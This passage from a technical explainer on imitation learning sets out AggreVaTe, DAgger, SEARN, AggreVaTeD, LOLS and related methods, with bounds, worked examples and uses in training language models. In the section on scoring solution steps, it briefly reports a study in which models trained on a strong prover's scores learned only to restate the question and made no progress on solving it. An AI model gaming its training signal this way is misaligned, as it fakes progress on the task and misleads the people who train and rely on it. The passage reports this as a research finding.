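- **The last term** allows for the expert's part in the roll-ins. Q_max is the highest cost-to-go that any action can have. This term also goes to zero as N grows.

In the long run, the learner's extra cost is therefore at most Tε_class. Unlike DAgger's bound of uTε, this bound doesn't treat every error as if it were the worst one. Suppose Π contains only the two learners from the road with 99 ordinary decisions and one at the edge. Learner 2 has the lower extra cost, 0.0595 per decision, so AggreVaTe's bound is 5.95 per trip, which is exactly Learner 2's true extra cost.

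The proof begins with the performance difference lemma, by which the extra cost of the policy used in round i is T times its average advantage in the states it reaches. A policy π̄ that picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each trip and sticks with it has an extra cost equal to the average over the rounds. V^E cancels when policies are compared on the same states, so the no-regret property applies to advantages as well as to costs-to-go. The average advantage over the rounds is therefore that of the best fixed policy plus ε_regret. The best fixed policy's average advantage is at most ε_class, since the expert can't do better at any decision than take the lowest-cost action. The best of the N policies, π̂, costs no more than one picked at random, so the bound for π̄ also holds for π̂.

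The last term is needed because an expert who shares the roll-in can lead the car to states the learner wouldn't have reached alone. The chance that the expert makes any of the decisions in round i is at most Tβᵢ, so the effect fades once βᵢ is well below 1/T. With the default setting, only the first round contributes, and the term is at most 2TQ_max/N. Even so, on a lap of 1,000 decisions that cost at most 1 each, this bound exceeds the highest possible cost of the whole lap for the first 2,000 rounds. DAgger's kart stopped falling off its track after fifteen rounds. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding the eventual result of training, but is little help in estimating how long training takes.

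The bound is also looser than necessary when the expert makes mistakes, because comparing the learner with the lowest-cost action instead of the expert's own choice can only raise the bound. If the comparison is with the expert's choice, the best policy's average advantage can be negative, and the learner can outperform the expert. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert has no reason to correct the expert's mistakes.

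Ross and Bagnell call their theorem a regret reduction and DAgger's theorem an error reduction. An error reduction counts every disagreement with the expert, even those no learner could avoid, such as when the expert chooses unpredictably between two equally good lanes. Such disagreements add nothing to ε_class.

Ross and Bagnell add that supervised learning without interaction can't achieve a similar bound that grows only linearly with T. Later results on behaviour cloning by Foster and colleagues qualify this claim. AggreVaTe also gets more information than an expert's choice of actions. Viano and colleagues call this information *value feedback*. To provide it, someone has to define and measure the cost of a run, which DAgger doesn't require.

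### The guarantee for regression

Ross and Bagnell's second theorem deals with limited data, actions tried uniformly at random, and a policy based on regression. If each round has m trips, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + 2T √|A| √(ε̂_class + ε̂_regret + O(√(log(1/δ)/(Nm)))) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN))

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, and the two errors with hats are squared prediction errors. The term ε̂_class is the gap in error between the best model in the learner's class and the best possible predictor, so it excludes noise that no model could predict.

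The factor of 2 comes from choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost. If every prediction in a state is off by at most e, the chosen action's true cost can be up to 2e higher than the best action's. The gap can be this large when the prediction is e too low for the chosen action and e too high for the best one.

The factor √|A| arises because random trials measure the average error over all actions, while a decision can depend on the largest error. If a model is wrong about only one action in 100, its average squared error is a hundredth of the squared error for that action. With three steering actions, √|A| is about 1.7. With 100 steering angles it is 10, so this version of the algorithm needs a squared error about 33 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

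Because the bound takes the square root of the errors, the squared error has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed extra cost. The number of trips, Nm, is under two square roots, so halving the part of the bound that comes from limited data takes 16 times as many trips. Ross and Bagnell note that the outer root comes from using squared-error regression, and that some other reductions avoid it.

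Suppose a model for the 100-decision road chooses among three actions and has a typical prediction error of 1, which is excellent when costs can exceed 1,000. The main part of the bound is then 2 × 100 × 1.73 × 1, or about 346, while even Learner 1's true extra cost is only 10.99. The theorem covers the case where every prediction error leads to a bad choice. But a model whose errors never exceeded 1 couldn't confuse the safe and fatal actions at the edge, because their costs differ by 1,000.

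### The price of data

Cost estimates take much longer to collect than labels. A lap of 1,000 decisions gives DAgger 1,000 labels but AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. At 200 seconds a lap, collecting 1,000 estimates would take about 56 hours of driving, with the expert at the wheel for roughly half of it. Trying all three steering actions in every sampled state would triple the expert's driving time.

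Most of these estimates would also be for harmless moments. On the road with one dangerous decision in 100, a trip provides information about the fatal turn only if t falls on that decision and the action chosen at random is that turn. With three actions, this happens about once in 300 trips.

Ross and Bagnell acknowledge the problem and say that DAgger is more practical in many settings. They suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and then refining it with AggreVaTe, for instance by a few more steps of gradient descent, so that fewer of its demanding rounds are needed. This seems sensible, because costs matter most for the mistakes the learner can't avoid.

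A recent method for training language models switches from learner to expert partway through a task, as AggreVaTe does, but uses DAgger's labels. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained models to fix faults in real software over many turns of searching, editing and testing. In what they call an AggreVaTe-style rollout, the student model works for a random number of turns, and then a stronger teacher model takes over, with no trial action in between. The teacher supplies the correct action for every turn, including the student's, and all these labels have equal weight. Tests at the end show whether the repair worked. That result could serve as a crude cost-to-go, but the training doesn't use it to weight the labels.

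With students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, this method did better than both training on the teacher's own runs and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from the final result, and it was competitive with on-policy distillation. A DAgger-style version, which chose between student and teacher at random on every turn, did best. It solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues note that weak students acting alone often fail early in a long task. Having a teacher take over therefore helps even when nobody measures the consequences of the student's mistakes, because it produces examples of the later stages.

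### SEARN and its shortcut

Cost estimates are much easier to get in some language tasks, and an earlier algorithm, SEARN, had already used them there. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN for problems whose answers have many connected parts, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A program can label the words from left to right, using its earlier labels as clues, so one wrong label can lead to others. The training sentences come with correct labels, so the expert can be a program that looks them up.

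SEARN starts with the expert as its current policy. In each round it runs the current policy on the training sentences, tries every possible label at each position, and lets the *current policy* complete the sentence to measure each label's cost. It trains a new classifier on these costs and blends it with the old policy. For each word, the blend uses the new classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. The expert's share shrinks each round, and SEARN removes what is left at the end. Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, point out that each classifier learns only from the latest round, whereas DAgger keeps the data from every round.

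The theory behind SEARN calls for tiny steps. With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, Daumé and colleagues prove that the final policy's loss exceeds the expert's by at most

2T ℓ_avg ln T + (1 + ln T) c_max / T

where ℓ_avg is the classifiers' average cost-sensitive loss and c_max is the expected loss of the worst possible answer. A ten-word sentence would need about 4,600 rounds, and a lap of 1,000 decisions about 14 billion. The steps have to be this small because the proof assumes that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy, and it has to make more than one change per sentence unlikely. In practice the disagreements are rare, and the researchers chose β by testing on held-out data.

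Completing sentences with the current policy is slow because the policy is partly random, so a reliable cost estimate may require many completions for each label. Daumé and colleagues therefore proposed letting the expert complete the sentence instead. They reported that on easy problems this did about as well as averaging many completions, and that it usually did better than a single completion, which is noisy. They justified it as an approximation that should work when the current policy is already good.

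Ross and Bagnell gave the shortcut a firmer basis with the lemma behind AggreVaTe, which uses the expert's cost-to-go directly. Their guarantee therefore doesn't require the expert's cost-to-go to be close to the learner's. They show that SEARN with the shortcut is a special case of AggreVaTe. In this case, the policies are random blends and the online learner is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves the blend a little towards a new policy in each round. AggreVaTe also allows other ways to update the policy, including some that produce a single deterministic policy.

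The shortcut makes the advantages very simple in some tasks. When the score is the number of wrong labels, the expert gets every later word right whatever came before, so a wrong label has an advantage of exactly 1 and a correct label has an advantage of 0. AggreVaTe then minimises the same count of errors as DAgger. The advantages differ under scores such as F1, which is common for finding names in text and gives credit only for complete names, so a wrong label inside a long name can lose the credit for the whole name.

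### How many runs it takes

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, restates AggreVaTe in a form that shows how much data it needs. The learner has a finite list of policies, Π, and gives each one equal weight at first. In each round it draws a policy according to the weights, runs it to a random time, and finds out the expert's cost-to-go for every action in the state it has reached. It then updates all the weights. After i rounds, with s₁ to sᵢ as the states reached, the weight of a policy π is proportional to

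exp(−η [Q^E(s₁, π(s₁)) + … + Q^E(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))])

where η sets the size of the updates. A policy loses weight whenever it would have chosen an expensive action. One run is enough to update a million policies, because the learner only has to look up what each of them would have done in that state.

Suppose Π contains the expert's policy and the total cost of a trip lies between 0 and 1. Li proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within a gap g of the expert's cost after a number of runs of order

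(T²/g²) log(|Π|/δ)

It needs |A| times as many cost-to-go values. The T² appears because each run samples only one of the T decisions. After N runs, the average extra cost per decision is uncertain by roughly 1/√N, so the total over a whole trip is uncertain by roughly T/√N.

For 100 decisions, a million policies, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 17 million runs, ignoring a constant factor. Under the same assumption about Π, the bound for behaviour cloning by Foster and colleagues requires about 1,400 recorded trips, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same state. These are worst-case figures from different proofs, so their ratio shouldn't be taken literally. Still, on this evidence, there is little reason to estimate costs when the learner can copy a consistent expert.

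Li's guarantee requires Π to contain the expert. Otherwise, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of policies rather than to its logarithm, even if one policy performs as well as the expert. Li's version also needs a separate weight for each policy, which is impossible for a neural network because each setting of its millions of parameters is a different policy.

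## Training neural networks with AggreVaTeD

In every round, AggreVaTe trains a new policy on the data from all rounds so far. This takes a lot of computation when the policy is a large neural network. If each round adds 50 trips, the network has to learn from 5,000 trips by round 100. Even if each retraining went through the data only once, the 100 rounds together would process 252,500 trips. Networks usually need many passes, so the real total would be much higher.

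*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) replaced the retraining with a single gradient step. In each round, the current network makes some trips, and a small change to its weights makes the actions with high expert costs less likely. The engineer can then discard the trips, so 100 rounds process only 5,000 in total. The extra D stands for "differentiable", because the action probabilities have to change smoothly with the weights.

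Gradient descent can replace full retraining because AggreVaTe's guarantee holds for any no-regret learner, and gradient descent is one when the loss is convex. But its average regret falls more slowly over N rounds, at order 1/√N, compared with (ln N)/N for full retraining on a strongly convex loss.

### The gradient

Let θ stand for the network's weights and π_θ(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The loss in round n is the average advantage of the policy's actions, in the states that the current policy reaches. Its gradient is

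∇ℓₙ(θ) = (1/T) E[ Σ_t Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s_t) A^E(s_t,a) ]

and the update subtracts a small multiple of this from θ. As before, using the cost-to-go instead of the advantage gives the same result, because V^E cancels.

In the earlier fog example, 95 straight stretches and five bends at the cliff edge looked the same on camera. Keeping up speed has an average advantage of 50 in the fog, and braking has one of 0.95. Suppose the network applies a logistic function to a number z to get its probability of keeping up speed, and that probability is 0.9. Its derivative with respect to z is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the derivative of the loss is 0.09 × (50 − 0.95), or about 4.4. The update therefore lowers z and makes braking more likely. If the loss counted disagreements instead, the averages would be 0.05 for keeping up speed and 0.95 for braking. The derivative would then be about −0.08, and the update would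 make the network even more likely to keep up speed.

In the same calculation, the derivative drops to about 0.005 if the network assigns probability 0.9999 to keeping up speed. Training can therefore be slow to correct a network that assigns a probability near 1 to a bad action, even when that action has a very high cost.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the sum over all of them is impossible. The learner then samples an action from its own policy, and the gradient, evaluated at the current weights, becomes

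∇ℓₙ(θ) = (1/T) E[ Σ_t (∇π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_θ(a_t|s_t)) A^E(s_t,a_t) ]

This is the importance weighting described earlier, except that the actions come from the learner's policy, whereas AggreVaTe can choose them uniformly at random. An action that the policy almost never takes therefore contributes almost no data.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning use the same formula but replace A^E with the learner's own advantage, A^π, which measures an action's relative cost when the *learner* chooses all later actions. An untrained learner tends to fail whatever it does first, so A^π is close to 0 for most actions and gives little guidance. A^E is informative from the first round because the expert can make use of a good first action.

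With A^π, the formula gives the true gradient of the learner's total cost, so a small enough step will reduce that cost. This isn't true with A^E, which assumes that the expert takes over after each action, when in fact the learner continues. A step can therefore lower the loss and still raise the total cost. AggreVaTe's guarantee comes from the no-regret argument, which applies to many rounds together.

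### The natural gradient and the missing guarantee

Equal changes to two weights can have very different effects. One may alter the steering in every state and the other hardly anywhere. Sun and colleagues' second version of the algorithm therefore limits how much each step changes the action probabilities, instead of how much it changes the weights:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η I(θₙ)⁻¹ ∇ℓₙ(θₙ)

Here I(θₙ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each combination of weights. This update, called the natural gradient, approximates exponentiated gradient, a simpler rule for problems with a limited number of states. Exponentiated gradient multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η Q^E(s,a)) and then rescales the probabilities. The approximation is good only for small steps. Li's version of AggreVaTe applies a similar rule to the weights of whole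 policies.

For a network with a million weights, the Fisher matrix would have a trillion entries. But an estimate from 50 trips fits in a table of a million rows and 50 columns, and the algorithm can use this table to calculate the step without writing out the full matrix.

As with DAgger, the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. The loss is convex in the action probabilities but not in the network's weights, so gradient descent can settle on poor weights even when much better ones exist. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show the method works anyway.

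### How much the expert's costs can save

The theory in "Deeply AggreVaTeD" concerns learners simpler than neural networks, and compares imitation with learning by trial and error. The main example is a binary tree with S states. Each run starts at the top, goes left or right at every junction, and ends at a leaf with a random cost. Regret is the learner's total extra cost over N runs, compared with an expert that always heads for the best leaf.

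A reinforcement learner sees only the cost of the leaf it reaches and learns nothing about the other leaves. It therefore faces a multi-armed bandit problem with one arm per leaf, and its regret is at least of order √(SN) for some choice of costs.

With the expert's exact cost-to-go, a learner can rule out half the tree in one run. If the first run goes right at the top and the expert's costs show that left would have had a lower cost, the best leaf can't be in the right half, and the learner never has to go there again. The next run settles the choice at the next junction down, and so on. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states and 524,288 leaves, but the learner finds the best leaf in at most 19 runs. Its regret is of order ln S, however many more runs follow. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a reinforcement learner would need about 100 million runs to bring its average extra cost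 down to 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

The comparison leaves out the expert's work, which includes finding the best leaf before it can supply exact costs-to-go at the top of the tree. In addition, the ln S result applies to AggreVaTe with full retraining, not to AggreVaTeD's gradient steps.

Halving is unsafe when cost estimates are noisy, because one unlucky estimate could eliminate the best leaf. For this case, Sun and colleagues prove that AggreVaTeD with exponentiated gradient has a regret of order (ln S)^(3/2) √N, ignoring a term for the confidence level. The regret still grows slowly with the size of the tree, but it now also grows with the number of runs.

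For general problems with a finite number of states and actions, the imitation learning bound is lower than that of a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm by a factor of about √(T|A|S). Both bounds are upper limits, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has to be that much slower.

### Robots and handwritten algebra

Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD on four standard control simulations, with 50 runs per round:

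| Task | Source of the expert's future costs | Score compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | a trained value network | 25% higher |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link arm | a trained value network | 5.8% higher |
| Acrobot, seeing positions but not speeds | a trained value network | 92% of the expert's |
| Walker: make a two-legged figure walk | one roll-out per estimate | 5.4% higher |
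| Hopper: make a one-legged figure hop | one roll-out per estimate | 97% of the expert's |

The networks were small, with 16 hidden units for the first two tasks and 64 for Walker and Hopper. The version of Acrobot without speeds used an LSTM, a recurrent network that can remember earlier observations. Where the learner beat the expert, it did so by favouring actions with a negative advantage.

Acrobot shows the benefit of the expert's costs early in training. In runs of 200 decisions, an untrained network almost never swings the arm up, so a reinforcement learner has few successes to learn from. The two reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 out of 10 trials, and they made no progress when the learner could see only positions.

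These are good results for AggreVaTeD against reinforcement learning, but they don't show what weighting by cost adds to imitation, because the simulations include no comparison with DAgger, which also trains on the learner's own states. The curves also plot the score of the best policy found so far, so they can never fall, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a method's performance.

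None of the tasks has a catastrophic outcome either. At worst, the pole or the robot falls and the run earns no more reward. Early policies fall all the time, so training includes plenty of examples of falls. A rare mistake with far worse consequences than an ordinary failed run would be a much harder test.

AggreVaTeD was also compared with DAgger on working out the structure of handwritten algebra from images. A parser links each symbol to the one it depends on, and its score is the share of correct links. During training, the expert can look up the right answer. The dataset has 400 sets of equations, with 10% kept for testing. AggreVaTeD with an LSTM scored 0.924, and an earlier DAgger system scored 0.832.

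The DAgger system used a support vector machine, however. With a plain network instead of an LSTM, AggreVaTeD scored 0.851, only 0.019 above DAgger. Most of the LSTM version's 0.092 lead over DAgger therefore seems to come from the LSTM's memory. That lead is also smaller than the spread of 0.10 that Sun and colleagues report for AggreVaTeD's scores. The LSTM scored 0.813 when it learned only from the expert's own runs. AggreVaTeD improved on that by 0.111, but the experiment can't separate the effect of interaction from that of cost weighting.

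### Letting another model finish the text

Roll-outs are much easier with text than with robots because the state is just the text so far, so a program can return to any point and let a different model continue. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, used this to apply AggreVaTeD to language models. The learner writes a text, a program picks a point in it, and a second model, the guide, continues from there. A reward function scores the result. A value network learns to predict the guide's scores, and the advantages come from these predictions. The learner is then updated with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

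The guide in these experiments was the fine-tuned model that the learner started from, not a stronger one, with a sampling rule that leaves out unlikely words. For summaries of Reddit posts, another language model compared each result with a reference summary that people had preferred. It chose AggreVaTeD's summary 49.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the fine-tuned model and 54.3% for ordinary PPO, in which the learner finishes its own texts. Each method had only one training run. On film reviews, where the aim was a positive tone, AggreVaTeD scored 0.95, the fine-tuned model 0.55 and PPO 0.97.

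AggreVaTeD thus improved on its guide but did slightly worse than reinforcement learning without one. This is plausible because the guide's advantages favor words that lead to good text when the guide finishes it, and a learner that has overtaken the guide needs feedback based on a stronger model. The highest score on the summaries, 55.0%, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the guide wrote some of the openings and the learner finished them.

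### Scoring the steps of a solution

A language model may write dozens of steps before it reaches an answer, and rewarding only the answer gives little information about which steps were useful. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse tasks with n parts, where the model completes each part with probability p. If only complete success earns a reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is of order p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, this is about 0.11 for 20 parts and 0.01 for 40. They instead reward intermediate results that also appear in a reference solution, so no expert has to complete the learner's partial solutions.

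Another way is to measure how each step changes an expert's chance of finishing correctly, which is the same quantity as AggreVaTe's advantage. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the cost-to-go is the probability that the expert gets the answer wrong, so a step that reduces the expert's chance of success from 70% to 40% has an advantage of 0.3.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call the model that does the finishing a prover. They note the resemblance to AggreVaTe and AggreVaTeD, but they want the learner to surpass the prover, so they combine the prover's advantage with the learner's own cost-to-go. With costs instead of rewards, each step's score is

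Q^π(s,a) + α A^E(s,a)

where α sets the prover's influence. A separate network learns to predict the advantages from sampled completions. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, these scores gave more than 7% higher accuracy than rewarding the final answer alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data.

The strongest available prover doesn't necessarily give the best scores. A prover that can finish the solution from any point gives every step an advantage of about 0, so a learner isn't penalized for restating the question instead of solving it. Setlur and colleagues found that training on the cost-to-go of strong provers produced models that only rephrased the question.

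The experiments used provers that sample K solutions from the learner and keep the best one. If the learner's chance of success is q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the learner has a 20% chance of success after one step and a 40% chance after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 59% and 87%, a difference of 28 percentage points. With K = 32, both are above 99.9% and the difference almost disappears. When the scores were used to guide a search for solutions, K = 4 did better than both 2 and 32. In another test, a model with 27 billion parameters benefited more from a prover with 9 billion than from one its own size.

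With a very strong expert, the performance difference lemma still gives the correct total cost, but it assigns that cost very late. If a learner restates the question until it runs out of space, the early steps that waste the space incur almost no cost, because the expert could still finish from there. Nearly all of the cost comes at the point where even the expert could no longer finish.

Scoring steps can also reduce computation. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and some earlier methods in theory had to search over complete answers. Viano and colleagues show that a learner with a suitable model of the expert's future costs can avoid that search by updating its probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

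Robots can't easily use scores of this kind. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that estimating the chance of success requires many runs from the same state, and a robot can't return to a state at will. The paper therefore proposes a different reward for robots.

### Taking over without measuring costs

Some methods for training language models have an expert take over partway through a task but don't use the outcome as a cost. Li and colleagues did this for software repair. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also switches from the learner to a stronger model at a random step and uses the combined runs as training examples.

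On-policy distillation usually uses only the expert's probabilities for what the learner has written, without having the expert take over. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that these probabilities don't reflect the consequences of delay. In a household or shopping task with a limited number of turns, one more search is usually reasonable, but a learner that keeps searching runs out of turns.

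The expert made eight attempts to finish the task from each of the states where an untrained learner disagreed with it most. It succeeded more often than the learner had: 44.2% against 39.9% on household tasks, 10.2% against 6.1% on shopping and 27.5% against 18.6% on science experiments. So the expert was still useful in these states, although most of its attempts failed.

Zhao and Yu then used successful takeovers to correct the expert's scores. They judged success by agreement among the takeovers or by using another language model, so this step needs no reward. When the expert sees a successful takeover, it gives lower probabilities to the learner's hesitation and searching. They trained a copy of the expert to give the same probabilities without seeing the takeover, then used it as the scorer for ordinary distillation. Learners trained this way did better than those from three rival methods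 in all twelve combinations of models and tasks, by an average of 12.8 percentage points over the best rival, though each combination had only one training run. The results suggest that an action's consequences contain information that the expert's token probabilities lack, even when nobody turns those consequences into an explicit cost.

Two other recent methods measure a step's consequences by what the learner can do next, so a good step gets no credit if the learner can't follow it up. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) compares the learner's chance of success after its own step with its chance after a step supplied by the expert. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights the expert's suggested actions by their advantage when the learner continues from there. Testing each suggestion would take a separate set of runs, so the method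 estimates these advantages by reweighting runs the learner has already made.

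## When the learner is less able than the expert

AggreVaTe calculates an action's cost as if the expert will finish the run, but in real use the learner has to finish it. If an action leads to a situation that the expert would handle easily and the learner can't, the action's cost-to-go is far too low. Ross and Bagnell pointed out this failure when they introduced the algorithm, using the example of a driver choosing between two roads to the same destination.

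### Two roads

A driver can take a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side or a longer road with no cliffs. Ross and Bagnell give no figures, so the costs here are illustrative. The narrow road costs 10 if the driver reaches the end and 1,000 if the driver falls, while the long road always costs 20. The expert never falls, so its cost-to-go at the fork is 10 for the narrow road and 20 for the long one, and AggreVaTe therefore trains the learner to take the narrow road.

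Suppose that every policy available to the learner falls off the narrow road 20% of the time. The learner's expected cost there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208, more than ten times the cost of the long road. More data wouldn't help, because 10 and 20 are already the expert's exact costs. The learner should take the long road whenever its chance of falling off the narrow one exceeds about 1%, but the expert's cost-to-go doesn't depend on that chance.

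This is consistent with the performance difference lemma, by which the advantages add up to the learner's exact extra cost. If the learner takes the narrow road, its choice at the fork has an advantage of 0 and each fall has one of 990, for an average total of 198. If it takes the long road, the total is the 10 from the fork. The lemma ranks the two policies correctly because each policy's advantages are summed over the states that it reaches itself.

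However, AggreVaTe compares policies on the same collection of states. After a few rounds on the narrow road, most of those states come from that road. A policy that would take the long road is then assigned a cost of 10 for its choice at the fork, plus 198 for the mistakes it would make on the narrow road, which it never uses. Its total of 208 looks worse than the 198 for a policy that takes the narrow road.

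The 198 is also the value of Tε_class, the part of AggreVaTe's guarantee that more training can't remove. The guaranteed cost is therefore at most 10 + 198 = 208, a correct bound but not a very useful one when a policy with a cost of 20 is available. Testing every round's policy at the end would reveal the mistake only if some round had produced a policy that takes the long road, and training discourages that in every round.

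The gradient version, AggreVaTeD, fails in the same way. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, split the true gradient of the learner's cost into two parts. One part reflects how changing the policy affects the learner's actions in the states it now reaches, and the other reflects how it affects which states the learner reaches. AggreVaTeD uses only the first. Let q be the learner's probability of taking the narrow road. Raising q saves 10 at the fork, so AggreVaTeD's derivative is −10. But raising q also sends the learner more often to a road where its mistakes cost 198 on average. The true derivative is −10 + 198 = 188, so AggreVaTeD raises q when it should lower it.

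Ross and Bagnell call such cases "pathological", and a weak learner doesn't always run into them. If the learner's mistakes also added 198 to the cost of the long road, the narrow road would still be the better choice. Using the expert's costs does harm only when they underestimate the learner's costs more for some actions than for others, as when a shortcut takes more skill.

### Experts with more information

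A learner can also be less able because it lacks information. Suppose the narrow road splits around a rock, and one side has collapsed. The expert knows which side from a report, but the learner has to guess and falls half the time, for an expected cost of 505. If it stopped before the rock to look, it could choose the safe side for a total cost of 15, including 5 for the stop. But AggreVaTe trains the learner not to stop, because the expert, who doesn't need to look, has a cost-to-go of 15 for stopping and 10 for driving on.

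In the earlier fog example, AggreVaTe handled missing information well because the average costs favoured braking, which was useful immediately. Looking, however, is useful only for a later decision, which the expert would make correctly anyway. A larger network can't solve this problem either, because the information isn't in its input.

One solution is to choose an expert that lacks the same information as the learner. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, tested this on the problem of assigning patients to physicians when arrivals are unpredictable and each physician has limited capacity. Their experts were optimisation programs, some of which were given the future arrivals, some of which ignored the uncertainty, and some of which planned for several possible futures. Learners trained on the experts that planned for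 several futures consistently did best, even though the fully informed experts had information that no real scheduler could have.

Gawas and colleagues also found that DAgger-style interaction was worthwhile mainly when the expert knew the future. With the other experts, training once on their demonstrations worked well. The experts didn't have to be perfect either. Stopping the optimiser within 2% of the best solution gave results comparable to those from near-optimal experts, for about half the computation. The study shows that the best-performing expert isn't always the best one to learn from, but it doesn't test AggreVaTe directly, because its learners copied actions and didn't use costs-to-go.

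### Letting the learner finish

The most direct remedy is to measure the *learner's* cost-to-go, as SEARN does in its original form. The costs at the fork would then be 208 and 20, so the learner would take the long road.

The learner's own costs can be too pessimistic, however. Suppose practice could reduce its chance of falling from 20% to 0.1%. The narrow road would then cost it 10.99 and be the better choice, but a learner that has switched to the long road gets no more practice on the narrow one.

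NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), which Ross and Bagnell proposed alongside AggreVaTe, has the learner practise in states that don't depend on where its current policy leads. It reverses the roles in AggreVaTe. The expert acts until a random time step, the algorithm tries an action there, and the current learner completes the trajectory. As in AggreVaTe, the algorithm trains the next policy on the data from all rounds so far. An expert isn't essential, since the starting states can come from any distribution ν that the engineer thinks important.

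For any policy π′ in the learner's class, the best policy π̂ that NRPI finds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + Tε_regret + T Q_max D(ν, π′)

D measures how much the practice states differ from those that π′ reaches, averaged over the trip. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they don't overlap. ε_regret and Q_max mean the same as in AggreVaTe's guarantee. This theorem compares the learner with the policies it could actually have, instead of with the expert, and has no ε_class term.

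The last term offsets this improvement. Suppose a trip has 100 decisions, with the fork near the start, and let π′ be the policy that takes the long road. If the practice states come from the expert, who always takes the narrow road, D is close to 2 and the last term is nearly 200,000, although no trip can cost more than 1,000. D would have to be 0.0001 to bring that term down to 10.

The problem is partly real and partly a weakness of the bound. The expert passes through the fork, so NRPI can try the long road from there and find that it costs 20, provided the learner can already drive it. But none of the practice decisions would be on the long road. Adding recordings of a second driver who takes that road would fix this. If half the states came from each driver, however, D would still be about 1 and the bound would remain useless. Ideally, the practice states would move towards those of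 the best policy in the class during training, but Ross and Bagnell knew of no method that guarantees this. They report no experiments with NRPI.

Two language-model methods described earlier, from the 2026 papers *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* and *When to Follow the Teacher*, also evaluate a step by what the learner can do after it.

### Sharing the roll-outs

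LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), the main algorithm in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, uses both kinds of cost. The learner drives up to the decision under study. After each trial action, the expert finishes the run with probability β; otherwise the learner finishes it. With β = 1/2, the narrow road has an average cost of (10 + 208)/2 = 109, so the learner correctly takes the long road.

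Averaging reduces the optimistic bias from the expert but doesn't remove it. If the learner falls only 1.5% of the time, the narrow road's true cost for it is about 24.9, but the mixed estimate is about 17.4, so LOLS wrongly chooses the narrow road. At β = 1/2, LOLS switches to the long road only when the chance of falling exceeds about 2%, twice the correct threshold.

Chang and colleagues prove that expert roll-outs can mislead a learner badly whenever the expert is imperfect or outside the learner's class. In such cases, changing a single decision might improve the policy enormously, and yet the training costs favour leaving it alone. Their guarantee for LOLS is

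β [J(π̄) − J(π_E)] + (1 − β) Σ_t [J(π̄) − L_t] ≤ Tδ_N

Here π̄ picks one of the N learned policies at random for each trip, and L_t is the lowest expected cost that the learner could achieve by changing only how it makes decision t. If training goes well, δ_N is small. The learner then either does about as well as the expert and has little to gain from changing any one decision, or does much better than the expert.

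Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted class of policies, δ_N may not reach zero, because the best action when the expert completes the rest of the task may not be the best when the learner does. Reaching a policy that no single change can improve may also take on the order of 2^T updates, or about a million for 20 decisions. This worst case holds even for an algorithm that knows the exact effect of each single change.

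Chang and colleagues tested the choice of roll-out on parsing sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, where the score is the percentage of words linked to the correct parent word. In all these runs, the learner made the decisions before the trial action:

| Expert | Expert finishes | Either finishes (β = 1/2) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Acts well only when the choice is obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
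| Picks any legal action | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing is clearly the safest choice when nobody knows how good the expert is. In the top row, which is the most relevant to a weak learner, expert roll-outs worked as well as mixed ones, even though the optimal expert always reached the best parse still available and the learner was far from able to do so. The optimism of the expert's roll-outs apparently did little harm in this task. On labelling parts of speech, mixing reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 94.1%. The expert's roll-outs already give the exact cost of a wrong label there, so the learner's roll-outs could only add noise.

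### Delaying the expert's takeover

THOR, from Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, counts the learner's own costs for k decisions and then adds an estimate of the expert's future cost. In each state s₁, the policy should minimise

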